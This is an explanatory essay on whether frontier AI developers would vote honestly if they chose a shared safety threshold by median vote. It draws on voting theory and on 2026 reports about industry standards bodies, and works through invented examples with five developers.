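# Choosing a Shared AI Safety Threshold by Median Vote: When Developers Have Reason to Vote Honestly

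## Shared safety thresholds and the developers who would set them

A frontier AI safety threshold is a limit beyond which a company may not train or release an AI model unless agreed safeguards are in place. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. The companies that train them, known as developers, disagree about how strict the limit should be, but several want one limit for all. They could choose it by a vote. Each developer would name the threshold it prefers, the answers would be sorted from strictest to laxest, and the middle answer, the median, would become the shared threshold. A theorem in voting theory gives conditions under which no voter can gain by answering falsely, but it is much less clear whether AI developers meet those conditions.

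### Limits on risk and limits on capability

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. For frontier AI, they prefer it to the broader definition in the general standard ISO 31000, under which risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.

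A risk threshold limits probability and severity together, usually by fixing the severity and capping the probability. A hypothetical rule might require that the chance of a developer's models causing a disaster that kills a thousand or more people stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. A capability threshold limits what a model can do. For example, a developer might have to add defined safeguards before releasing any model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen.

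A model's risk depends on more than its capability. To get from the pathogen example to a yearly probability of disaster, an analyst has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards would stop them, how many of the rest would succeed in an actual laboratory, and how many people would die if they did. Two equally capable models can therefore carry very different risks, for example if one is available only through monitored access while anyone can download the other and remove its safeguards.

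Developers' own safety frameworks have relied mostly on capability thresholds, with different thresholds for different types of risk. These thresholds appeal to developers because they can test a model's capabilities before release. However, Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on context, prompting and the tools connected to it, and they call the existing methods for anticipating misuse immature. A risk threshold is closer to what people worry about, but no test measures risk directly, so somebody has to estimate it.

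Some other industries have explicit limits on risk. Aviation regulators cap the expected rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour, and nuclear regulators cap the expected rate of severe core damage per year of reactor operation. Engineers in both fields can estimate these rates from component failure rates and long operating records, but frontier AI developers have little data of either kind. Ziosi and colleagues cite an AI risk management framework that borrows from nuclear power and aviation, but they find that the use of such methods on frontier AI remains limited and describe the field as lacking a stable scientific consensus.

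In their account of the risk management process, an organisation first sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable, then identifies and analyses particular risks, compares them with the criteria, and reduces them until they are acceptable. Developers could settle the criterion by voting on a shared threshold, but they would still have to do the analysis. They could all accept a cap of 1 in 10,000, for example, and still disagree about whether a given model is under it.

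### Why developers want a common limit, and how far apart they are

Suppose one developer holds back a finished model for six months to build safeguards, while a laxer rival releases an equally capable model immediately. The rival gets the customers and the revenue that pays for the next model. The public may be hardly any safer, since a model with the same dangerous abilities is on the market anyway. A developer that foresees this may release early even if it would rather wait. A shared threshold removes the losses that come from rivals being less cautious, provided those rivals are in the agreement.

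It is hard to say how much a cautious developer loses in practice. Austin (2026) argues in the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that AI companies and the officials who regulate them face every financial and political incentive to keep accelerating. That fits the account above but does not measure the loss. Some developers take the problem seriously enough to make their own commitments depend on what rivals do.

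The heads of three leading developers have publicly asked for common rules. Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They would also put one organisation in charge of writing the standards, checking that developers meet them and limiting access to any model it considers too dangerous. But they disagree about how much power government should have. Amodei, who has also urged a coordinated pause in frontier development, wants a federal agency that can block a release, modeled on the US aviation regulator.

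Developers who agree that there should be a standard may still disagree about how strict it should be, partly because of differences in risk tolerance, the level of risk a developer would accept in return for the benefits of going ahead. Altman contrasted his position with Anthropic's in an interview with Politico in October 2026. Austin quotes him as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Malmén (2026), in *Altman*, a Swedish summary of the interview, reports that Altman expects people to do vastly more good than bad with AI. He rejects the view that the technology is so dangerous that a single laboratory in San Francisco should hold it, prevent every harm and ration out the benefits.

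*Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Altman accepts some risks from AI for the sake of its benefits but rejects catastrophic risks and loss of control. Less than two weeks before the interview appeared, he had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The quotation is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic weigh everyday harms differently, but little evidence of how far apart they are on the rare disasters that a safety threshold is mainly meant to prevent.

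Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so Amodei's calls for a pause and for a regulator with a veto are better evidence of a strict position. At the other end, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against creating any industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

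None of these statements contains a number, and they mix two kinds of disagreement. One developer may want a stricter rule than another because it tolerates less risk or because it believes the same model is more dangerous.

### The planned Standards Authority and the White House accord

Two arrangements from September 2026 come closest to giving developers a place to set a threshold together. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would operate without government oversight and that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

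The Authority would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan recounts that the three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李佳's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller list of the Authority's intended work. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run its own tests, or how it would divide testing with the US government's existing AI testing centre.

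Membership was also undecided. 李佳 reports that the first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would write its own criteria for which models need assessment. Some people in the industry fear that this would let the founders raise a barrier against competitors, especially open-model developers.

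The second arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed to: internal monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These layers concern how a company supervises itself, and none sets an acceptable level of risk. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, and these meetings could in principle produce a shared threshold.

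Enforcement is weak for both the accord and the Authority. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". The companies have not set out any enforcement powers for the Authority. Austin adds that FINRA's self-regulation works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the Authority has no such oversight and is unlikely to get it.

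Antitrust law is another obstacle, since an agreement among competitors to hold back products can break it. The developers have named it as the biggest barrier to coordinating on safety. Austin reads the accord as something like a soft waiver, because it gives federal approval to the regular meetings. But the administration could still use antitrust enforcement against coordination it dislikes. Trump had earlier threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development, and a strict shared threshold might look like such an attempt.

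The companies have published no voting rule for the Authority, and the reports on the accord don't mention one for the signatories' meetings. No one is known to have proposed or tried a median vote among AI developers. Applying one to them therefore relies on theory, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

### Five developers and the argument for a median vote

Imagine five developers that want to agree on a cap on the yearly probability of catastrophe. The word "catastrophe" stands for some level of harm on which they have already agreed. Each has an ideal threshold, the shared cap it would like best:

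| Developer | Ideal cap on the yearly probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A (strictest) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 |
| D | 1 in 1,000 |
| E (laxest) | 1 in 100 |

If all five report these figures truthfully, the median rule selects C's cap of 1 in 10,000, with two developers preferring a stricter cap and two a laxer one. The result depends on who has a vote. If only A, B and C voted, the median would be 1 in 100,000, and if only C, D and E voted, it would be 1 in 1,000, a hundred times laxer. The Authority's membership, which is undecided, would therefore matter as much as its voting rule. The public would have no vote in any of these versions, which is close to Austin's main complaint about how companies and officials now govern AI.

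Honesty is a concern because other natural rules reward lying. Suppose the five took the ordinary average of their figures. Truthful reports would give about 1 in 450, which is stricter than E's ideal of 1 in 100. E could raise the average to almost exactly 1 in 100 by claiming that its ideal was about 1 in 20. The others could anticipate this and adjust their own reports, and the final number would then depend as much on guesses about rivals as on anyone's view of risk.

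The case for the median rule is that it removes this temptation. Written out in full for AI developers, the argument has five premises:

1. **The threshold is one number.** Every option lies somewhere on a single line from strict to lax. A package of separate limits, say one for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks, does not fit on such a line.
2. **Preferences over it are single-peaked.** Each developer has one best point on the line, its peak, and likes other points less the further they lie from the peak on either side. C, for instance, must prefer 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The premise does not settle whether C prefers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, because those two lie on opposite sides of C's peak.
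3. **Developers care only about the result.** They attach no value to the vote itself, such as the impression a strict vote might make on customers or regulators.
4. **No developer's private information would change what the others want.** If D had alarming test results that would lead B to want a stricter cap, the premise would fail. Economists call that situation interdependent values.
5. **The result binds everyone.** A developer that dislikes the chosen threshold cannot leave the agreement or ignore it.

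The median rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no developer can get a result it prefers by reporting a false ideal threshold, whatever the others report.

Textbook statements of the theorem usually mention only that the options lie on a single line and that each voter's preferences have a single peak. They leave implicit three more assumptions, that voters know what they want, care only about the outcome, and can't leave. These three are reasonable for a committee choosing the temperature of its meeting room, but each needs checking for companies with secret test results, public reputations and the option of walking out. If any of the five assumptions fails, developers won't necessarily lie, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they can't gain by lying. Even if all five hold, the theorem doesn't show that the chosen threshold is safe, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 could still be too high.

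## Single-peaked preferences and why the median rule rewards honesty

The proof that the median rule is strategy-proof takes only a few lines, but it depends on exactly what "single-peaked" means.

### Rankings with one peak

Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) define single-peaked preferences in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*. The options have a fixed order that is the same for every voter. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if there is one option x, the peak, such that whenever y lies between x and z, the voter prefers x to y and y to z.

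Developer D's ideal cap on the yearly probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. From best to worst, D might rank the five caps in the running example like this:

1 in 1,000; 1 in 100; 1 in 10,000; 1 in 100,000; 1 in 1,000,000.

This ranking is single-peaked, because on each side of 1 in 1,000 the caps get worse for D the further away they are. The following ranking is not:

1 in 1,000; 1 in 100,000; 1 in 10,000; 1 in 100; 1 in 1,000,000.

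Here D prefers 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, even though both are on the same side of its peak and 1 in 10,000 is closer. D might have this preference if it thought that only a very strict cap would reassure the public, and that a moderately strict one would cost money without reassuring anyone.

Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five options are single-peaked, but single-peakedness doesn't limit how strongly D feels about any of the caps.

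### Why honest voting rules are rare

If a developer reports p and the others report the list r, the voting rule selects the threshold f(p, r). The rule is strategy-proof if every developer with true ideal p likes f(p, r) at least as much as f(q, r), for every p, every false report q and every r. Jennings and colleagues point out that honesty is then a voter's best strategy whatever it believes about the others, even if those beliefs are wrong.

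Most familiar voting rules fail this test. Suppose the five developers each vote for one of three caps, and the cap with the most votes wins. A and B vote for 1 in 100,000, C votes for 1 in 10,000, and D and E vote for 1 in 1,000. If ties go to the stricter cap, 1 in 100,000 wins. But if C prefers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, it can gain by misreporting its favourite and voting for 1 in 1,000, which then wins by three votes to two.

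Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that this problem affects every significant voting system in which chance plays no part. Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024), in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, state the theorem as saying that every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial if voters may hold any ranking and more than two options can win. Under a dictatorial rule, one particular voter always gets its favourite among the options that can win, however the others vote.

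There are several ways around the theorem. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategy-proof, but somebody has to choose the two thresholds beforehand. The developers could draw lots and adopt the winner's ideal, which would also be strategy-proof but would give E's cap of 1 in 100 a one-in-five chance. Jennings and colleagues note that if voters value outcomes in money and can make side payments, some strategy-proof rules treat all voters alike and choose efficiently. With a safety threshold, though, a developer might in effect be buying a laxer rule.

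The remaining option is to restrict the rankings that voters can hold, and single-peakedness is one of the most popular restrictions. Voters with single-peaked preferences can still gain by lying under some rules, as C did in the example above, so the choice of rule matters as well.

### The proof for a single developer

Suppose the number of developers is odd, and fix every report but one, honest or not. Let m be the median when the remaining developer reports its true ideal.

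1. If m is the developer's own ideal, it can't do any better.
2. If its ideal is laxer than m, any other report on the lax side leaves m in the middle, because the number of reports on each side hasn't changed. A report stricter than m can move the median only towards the strict end, away from the developer's ideal. Since its preferences are single-peaked, the developer likes that result less than m.
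3. If its ideal is stricter than m, the same argument works with the directions reversed.

In the running example, E can report 1 in 100, 1 in 2 or even certainty, and the median stays at 1 in 10,000. If D switches to the strict side and reports 1 in 1,000,000, the reports from strictest to laxest become 1 in 1,000,000 twice, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The median is then 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than the result D already disliked.

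The proof uses single-peakedness only to show that crossing over leaves a developer worse off. If D had the second ranking above, which is not single-peaked, it would prefer 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and would benefit from the same lie.

The theorem shows that a developer never does worse by voting honestly, but not that it always does better. E loses nothing by reporting 1 in 2 if it already knows how the others will vote. But exaggeration is risky for a developer that doesn't know. Suppose D reports 1 in 10, hoping to move the result closer to its ideal of 1 in 1,000, and the other four reports turn out to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20. The median is then 1 in 50, twenty times laxer than D wanted, whereas an honest report would have made D's ideal the median. Since exaggeration can backfire and can never help, a developer unsure of its rivals' positions has a positive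 reason to vote honestly.

### Developers that vote together

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning a standards body together, so we should ask whether a group of developers could gain by coordinating their votes. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues call a rule group strategy-proof if no group can misreport in a way that gives every member a result it prefers. The median rule is also group strategy-proof.

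Suppose a group of developers misreports to get a laxer result than the honest median m. With five developers, at least three have ideals at m or stricter. The median becomes laxer than m only if at least three reports are laxer than m, so at least one of those developers must report a threshold laxer than m. That developer is in the group, since everyone else reports honestly, and it prefers m to the new result. Any group that loosens the threshold therefore makes at least one of its own members worse off. The same argument applies to a group that wants a stricter result.

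D and E, for example, can't loosen the cap by themselves. They need help from A, B or C, all of whom would be worse off with a looser cap. This assumes that D and E have nothing else to offer. D could pay C to vote for a looser cap, or promise it a cheap computing contract, and C might accept. The theorem covers only preferences over thresholds, so it does not rule out bribes.

### The median against every other threshold

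The economist Duncan Black arrived at the median in a different way in 1948, 25 years before Gibbard's paper. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, a set of slides on Black's article about committees, explains that Black was looking for a motion that could defeat every other motion by a simple majority. He proved that if all members have single-peaked preferences, the motion at the median peak will defeat all the others.

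C's cap of 1 in 10,000 gets at least three of the five votes against any alternative, because A, B and C prefer it to any laxer cap, and C, D and E prefer it to any stricter one. An option that wins all its pairwise votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. C's cap wins even if the alternative is nobody's ideal, such as a compromise proposal of 1 in 3,000.

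Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no such winner. Suppose one developer ranks three caps in the order strict, middle, lax; another ranks them middle, lax, strict; and a third ranks them lax, strict, middle. Two of the three prefer strict to middle, two prefer middle to lax, and two prefer lax to strict, so every cap loses to another. This cycle arises because the third developer ranks the middle cap last, which is impossible under single-peaked preferences. Smith (2007), in *Black's Singlepeakedness theorem, Condorcet Voting Methods, and "Median voters"*, points out that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three options, so ruling out three-option cycles rules out all cycles.

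Black assumed that committee members would vote according to their real preferences. According to Vlek, Black's theorem implies that no voter or group could get a motion it preferred by voting differently. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues credit Black with both the majority-winner result and the strategy-proofness result. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, later found all the strategy-proof rules that are efficient and treat voters alike. Each rule adds some fixed votes to the voters' own and takes the median.

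For developers, the majority result has two practical uses. First, the threshold should be stable, because no proposal to replace 1 in 10,000 can win a majority of the five as long as nobody's ideal changes. Second, the developers can prevent anyone from controlling the agenda by writing down their ideals and taking the median, which requires no agenda. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, notes that Black's theorem assumes pairwise votes and an open agenda, in which any member can propose any option at any time. In a real committee, a chair could keep the median option from coming to a vote.

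The result applies when the options lie along a single line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that it does not carry over to options that differ in more than one dimension.

### The median compared with averages

Taking the average rewards exaggeration, as E's false claim of 1 in 20 showed, and which developer benefits depends on how they write down the numbers. The average may still look fairer, because every report affects it, while the median ignores how far out A and E are.

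E has the advantage when the group averages plain probabilities. To move the average from 1 in 450 to 1 in 100, E needs the five reports to add up to 0.05. The other four add up to 0.001111, so E reports 0.048889, or about 4.9%.

The stricter developers can do almost nothing about this. Even if A, B, C and D all report zero, E only has to raise its report to 5%. If A alone reports zero instead of 1 in 1,000,000, the average falls from 0.0022222 to 0.0022220.

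Very small probabilities are often easier to compare as powers of ten. The five caps then have exponents of −6, −5, −4, −3 and −2, and their average is −4, or 1 in 10,000. This equals the median only because the invented ideals are evenly spaced. Averaging the exponents gives A the advantage. A wants an average of −6, so the five exponents must add up to −30. The others contribute −14, so A gets its ideal by reporting −16, a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. E can't shift the average as far in the other direction, because no probability is higher than certainty, which has an exponent of 0. If E reported 0 and the rest were honest, the result would rise only to about 1 in 4,000. Even if B, C, D and E all reported 0, A could get its ideal by reporting −30.

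| Rule | Result if everyone is honest | Example of a profitable lie | Result after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | About 1 in 450 | E reports about 4.9% | 1 in 100, E's ideal |
| Average of exponents | 1 in 10,000 | A reports an exponent of −16 | 1 in 1,000,000, A's ideal |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | None exists | |

The developers could ban extreme reports, for example by accepting only figures from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100. That would stop E from exaggerating under the plain average, but D could still gain. D finds 1 in 450 too lax, and it could lower the average to about 1 in 495 by reporting 1 in 1,000,000.

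### Why the scale makes no difference to the median

The median is 1 in 10,000 whether the developers report probabilities or exponents. Switching between them changes the distances between the reports but not their order, so C stays in the middle. More generally, if g is any function that gives larger outputs for larger inputs, the median of g(x₁), …, g(x₅) is g of the median of x₁, …, x₅. Averages don't have this property, which is why the two averages above differ by a factor of about 22.

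Jennings and colleagues call this property ordinality. They show that, among strategy-proof rules on a continuous scale that treat voters alike and don't always give the same answer, the only ones with this property are those that select the report at a fixed place in the sorted list, such as the third-highest of five.

The median is useful for frontier AI, where there is no agreed way to measure risk, because it requires only that the developers agree which of two thresholds is stricter. Averaging would require them to settle first whether the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is the same size as the step from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, or far larger. The median would work even if the options were named safety levels instead of numbers.

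The developers would still need a common method for deciding whether a particular model is under the cap.

### An even number of developers

If E stayed out, four developers would vote and the two middle reports would be B's 1 in 100,000 and C's 1 in 10,000. Smith notes that any point between the two middle peaks wins or ties every pairwise vote, so majority voting can't choose among them. Vlek reports that in Black's account, a chair has to decide.

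Textbooks usually average the two middle numbers, but this brings back the problems of averaging. The plain average of B's and C's reports is 0.000055, or about 1 in 18,000. C could move the average to its ideal of 0.0001 by reporting 0.00019, which is still stricter than D's ideal. The result also depends on the scale, since averaging the exponents of the original reports would give about 1 in 32,000.

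Letting a chair choose between the two middle reports after seeing them can also reward misreporting. Suppose C knows that the chair's own ideal is 1 in 30,000 and that the chair prefers B's figure to C's. C could report 1 in 40,000 instead. The chair would choose that over B's 1 in 100,000, and C would also prefer it to B's figure.

The simplest solution is to decide before the vote whether the stricter or the laxer of the two middle reports always wins. The University of Edinburgh's *(Approximate) Mechanism Design on Restricted Domains* (2026), a set of lecture slides, notes that the proof for the median works almost unchanged for a rule that always picks the report at a given place in the order. The choice still matters here because one version gives a cap ten times stricter than the other. There is a case for choosing the stricter report in a safety agreement, since loosening a cap later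 is probably easier than undoing a catastrophe.

### Safety, fairness and compliance

A strategy-proof rule can select a dangerous threshold. If every developer in the example became a hundred times more tolerant of risk, the median would be 1 in 100, and each step of the proof would still hold. A rule that always adopted the laxest report would also be strategy-proof, as would a rule that ignored the votes and always chose the same number.

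Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, notes that when preferences are single-peaked, median-type rules can be Pareto efficient as well as strategy-proof. In the running example, this means that no other cap would be better for one developer without being worse for another. The median also minimizes the total distance between the result and the voters' ideals, whichever scale one uses to measure distance. Both properties concern only the developers' satisfaction, not the public's.

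It is debatable whether the result is fair even to the developers. Each gets one vote, regardless of its size or how much it stands to lose. A might believe that a cap of 1 in 10,000 is reckless, while D and E find it only a little inconvenient. The median ignores how strongly anyone feels, so it would be the same if A objected mildly and D and E objected strongly. This is part of the tradeoff for honest voting, because a rule that gave more weight to strong feelings would give every developer a reason to claim them.

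The proof shows that developers have reason to vote honestly, but not that they have reason to obey the resulting cap or report their models' risk accurately. A developer that voted honestly for a looser cap can still release a model that exceeds the chosen one, or claim that the model's risk is lower than it is.

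## Other honest rules: stricter quantiles, fixed votes and weights

The median is one of many strategy-proof rules. Some of the others would give the five developers a much stricter cap, and honesty alone is no reason to prefer the median.

### Moulin's theorem

Moulin's theorem covers every strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and depends only on their reported ideals. Such a rule adds fixed votes, which economists call phantom votes, to the real ones. The designers set the phantom votes before anyone reports an ideal, and nobody can change them afterward.

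*A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) states the theorem in two parts for n voters with single-peaked preferences.

- A rule is strategy-proof and treats voters alike if and only if it takes the median of the n reports and n + 1 phantom votes.
- It is Pareto efficient as well if and only if n − 1 phantom votes are enough to represent it. The result is then med{x₁, …, xₙ, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁}, where the x's are the reports and the b's are the phantoms.

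The phantoms can lie anywhere on the scale, including at either end. The first part requires the thresholds that can win to form an unbroken stretch of the scale. If only 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100 could win, knowing that C's ideal was 1 in 10,000 wouldn't be enough to tell which of the two C preferred, so C would have to report that preference as well.

These rules are strategy-proof. To any one developer, a phantom is another vote that it can't influence, so the proof for the plain median still works. Weymark adds that the theorem also holds for group strategy-proofness, so D and E can't both gain by lying together under any of these rules.

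More surprisingly, there are no other rules of this kind. Suppose every developer reports either the strict end of the scale or the lax end. If the rule treats developers alike, the result depends only on how many report the lax end. That number ranges from 0 to 5, which gives six results, and these are the phantoms. They also determine the result for every other set of reports. Under a strategy-proof rule, a developer whose report is laxer than the result could report the lax end instead without changing the result. Otherwise, a developer with suitable single-peaked preferences could gain by making that switch or reversing it.

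An efficient rule needs only four of the six phantoms. If all five developers want the strict end, any other result is worse for all of them, so one phantom must be at the strict end. For the same reason, another must be at the lax end. Removing both doesn't change the median.

The n reports and n − 1 phantoms always add up to an odd number, so there is also no tie to break when the number of developers is even. With four developers there are three phantoms, and putting two of them at the strict end selects the stricter of the two middle reports.

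The theorem allows many rules. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2016) gives the number of efficient, strategy-proof rules that treat voters alike as (n + K − 2)! / ((K − 1)! (n − 1)!) for n voters and K options. With five developers and only the five caps in the running example as options, there are 70 rules. If everyone reports honestly, 36 of them select C's cap, 16 select B's, 16 select D's, one selects A's and one selects E's.

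Moulin presented his result as a justification for the median, but it justifies the whole family equally well. Singling out the plain median requires another condition. Lederer (2025), in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, notes that the median is the only phantom rule that always selects an option when more than half of the voters rank it first. This argument from majority rule may not persuade someone who thinks a cap that is too lax is much worse than one that is too strict.

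### Stricter rules for the five developers

The simplest rules put every phantom at one end or the other. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) describes the plain median as the case with equal numbers at the two ends. Moving phantoms from the lax end to the strict end makes the rule select a stricter report:

| Phantoms at the strict end | Phantoms at the lax end | Report selected | Result | Developers needed to loosen the cap |
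|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Strictest | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | Second strictest | 1 in 100,000 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | Median | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | Second laxest | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | Laxest | 1 in 100 | 1 |

These are quantile rules, since each picks the report at a fixed place in the sorted list. They are also supermajority rules. With three phantoms at the strict end, the cap can be looser than a given level only if four of the five developers want it looser. Four developers want a cap of at least 1 in 100,000, but only C, D and E want a looser one, so the result is B's ideal. When the strictest vote wins, A can veto any loosening. It could insist on 1 in a billion and get it, and the rule would still be strategy-proof. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) adds that everyone has to agree on the order of the options before the vote, because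 otherwise a false report might change that order.

Gershkov and colleagues show that a series of ordinary ballots can replace phantom votes, which may sound odd to a company's board. For the four-of-five rule, a chair would propose the strictest cap first and adopt it if two developers voted yes. Only A would vote for 1 in 1,000,000, so the chair would move on to 1 in 100,000, which A and B would vote to adopt. Honest voting is a developer's best strategy as long as the others, once they vote yes, keep voting yes at every later stage. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the one for sealed reports.

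The majority needed can also rise as the cap gets looser. Gershkov and colleagues point to Nebraska, where the legislature can raise property taxes in line with inflation by a simple majority, needs three quarters for larger increases of up to 5%, and must hold a referendum beyond that. The developers could require three votes for any cap up to 1 in 10,000, four for anything looser up to 1 in 1,000, and all five beyond that. This rule has four phantoms, with two at the strict end, one at 1 in 10,000 and one at 1 in 1,000. With the original ideals, it gives the same result as the median. But if everyone except A came to want 1 in 100, this rule would set the cap at 1 in 1,000, while the median would set it at 1 in 100.

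Phantoms can also stand for people who have no vote. Suppose the agreement adds two fixed public votes at 1 in 1,000,000. Three of the seven votes are then at 1 in 1,000,000, and the median is the fourth strictest, B's 1 in 100,000. The four-of-five rule gives the same cap here. But if A and B both wanted 1 in 10,000,000, the four-of-five rule would adopt that figure, while the median with the public votes would be 1 in 1,000,000. A fixed vote pulls the result towards its own position, which can loosen the cap.

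### Who counts as a voter

All these rules assume that the list of voters is fixed. Suppose E has three affiliated companies that each vote in its place. The seven reports are then 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and three times 1 in 100. The median moves from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With five affiliates, it would move to E's ideal of 1 in 100. Every affiliate reports E's ideal truthfully, so a rule that only prevents false reports does not stop this.

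The same arithmetic is harmless if the developers agree to it in advance. In a weighted median, each report counts as many times as its voter's weight, so E with a weight of three would have the same influence as three affiliates. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) analyses a rule for four voters that counts one designated voter's report twice. If the reports are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the first voter's counts double, the result is 1. If the first and last voters swap reports, the result is 2. The rule doesn't treat voters alike, but it is strategy-proof, because a voter can change the result only by moving their report past it, which pushes the result further from the value they want.

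Weights might reflect computing power or the number of people who use a developer's models. Either would probably favour the largest companies, which are not necessarily the strictest. The developers would have to fix the weights without relying on figures that a company can inflate, or companies would have an incentive to misreport those figures instead of their ideal thresholds. Giving A a weight of three would tighten the cap to 1 in 100,000, and a developer with more than half the total weight would always get its own ideal.

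Computer scientists have studied unauthorised extra votes mainly because of online polls, where anyone can open several accounts. They call a rule false-name-proof if no voter can gain by using more than one identity. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reports that when voters may hold any ranking of the options and can submit several different votes, the only fully false-name-proof rules are those that ignore the votes.

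Single-peaked preferences allow more rules. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, prove that an efficient rule that treats all identities alike is false-name-proof if and only if all n − 1 phantoms lie at one point that does not change with the number of votes. The result is this point if it lies between the strictest and laxest reports, and otherwise the report nearest to it.

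If the point is at the strict end, the strictest vote wins. E could then register a hundred affiliates without loosening A's cap. If the point were 1 in 10,000, that would be the cap unless every developer wanted it stricter or every developer wanted it laxer.

This protection can move the result further from what most developers want. When four developers share one ideal and the fifth is stricter, the total distance between the result and the developers' ideals is four times as large under the strictest-vote rule as under the median. Todo and colleagues show that for any false-name-proof rule, the worst case gets worse roughly in proportion to the number of voters, even if the rule uses chance.

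Another approach is to allow some damage from false identities but try to limit it. *Safe Voting* (2020) describes a rule by Shahaf and colleagues that starts from a status quo. The rule finds the median, discards a set share of the most extreme votes on the side pulling the median away from the status quo, and takes the median again. If the new median is on the other side of the status quo, the status quo stays.

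Suppose the status quo is 1 in 1,000,000 and E votes through three affiliates. Discarding the two laxest of the seven votes removes two of E's three and restores the result to 1 in 10,000. But the rule discards votes even when nobody has cheated. If it removed E's single vote from the original five, four would remain. The rule breaks ties by adding a vote for the status quo, so the result would be 1 in 100,000. According to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), this line of work can guarantee that genuine voters can change the status quo only when fake voters are at most a third of the total.

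Frontier developers are large, well-known companies, so it would be simpler to check who owns them and give each corporate group one vote. This would be difficult for companies that are separate on paper but not fully independent, such as two developers with the same major investor, or a small developer that relies on a larger one for computing power. An agreement would need to define control as well as list its members.

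### Strength of feeling and the unrepresented public

A more basic objection to the median is that it ignores how much is at stake for each voter and leaves out the public, who would bear most of the risk. No choice of phantoms can give A's vote more weight when A cares more. Gershkov and colleagues show that without payments, a strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance must treat two voters alike if they rank the options in the same order, even if one cares much more than the other.

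If a developer's weight depended on how strongly it said it felt, developers could gain by overstating their feelings, much as they can gain by reporting extreme thresholds under an average. Gershkov and colleagues quote a 1907 letter to *Nature* in which Francis Galton complained that the average gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

Gershkov and colleagues offer a partial solution. Although the rule can't use reported stakes, its designer can estimate developers' likely stakes before the vote and place the phantoms to maximise the voters' expected total welfare.

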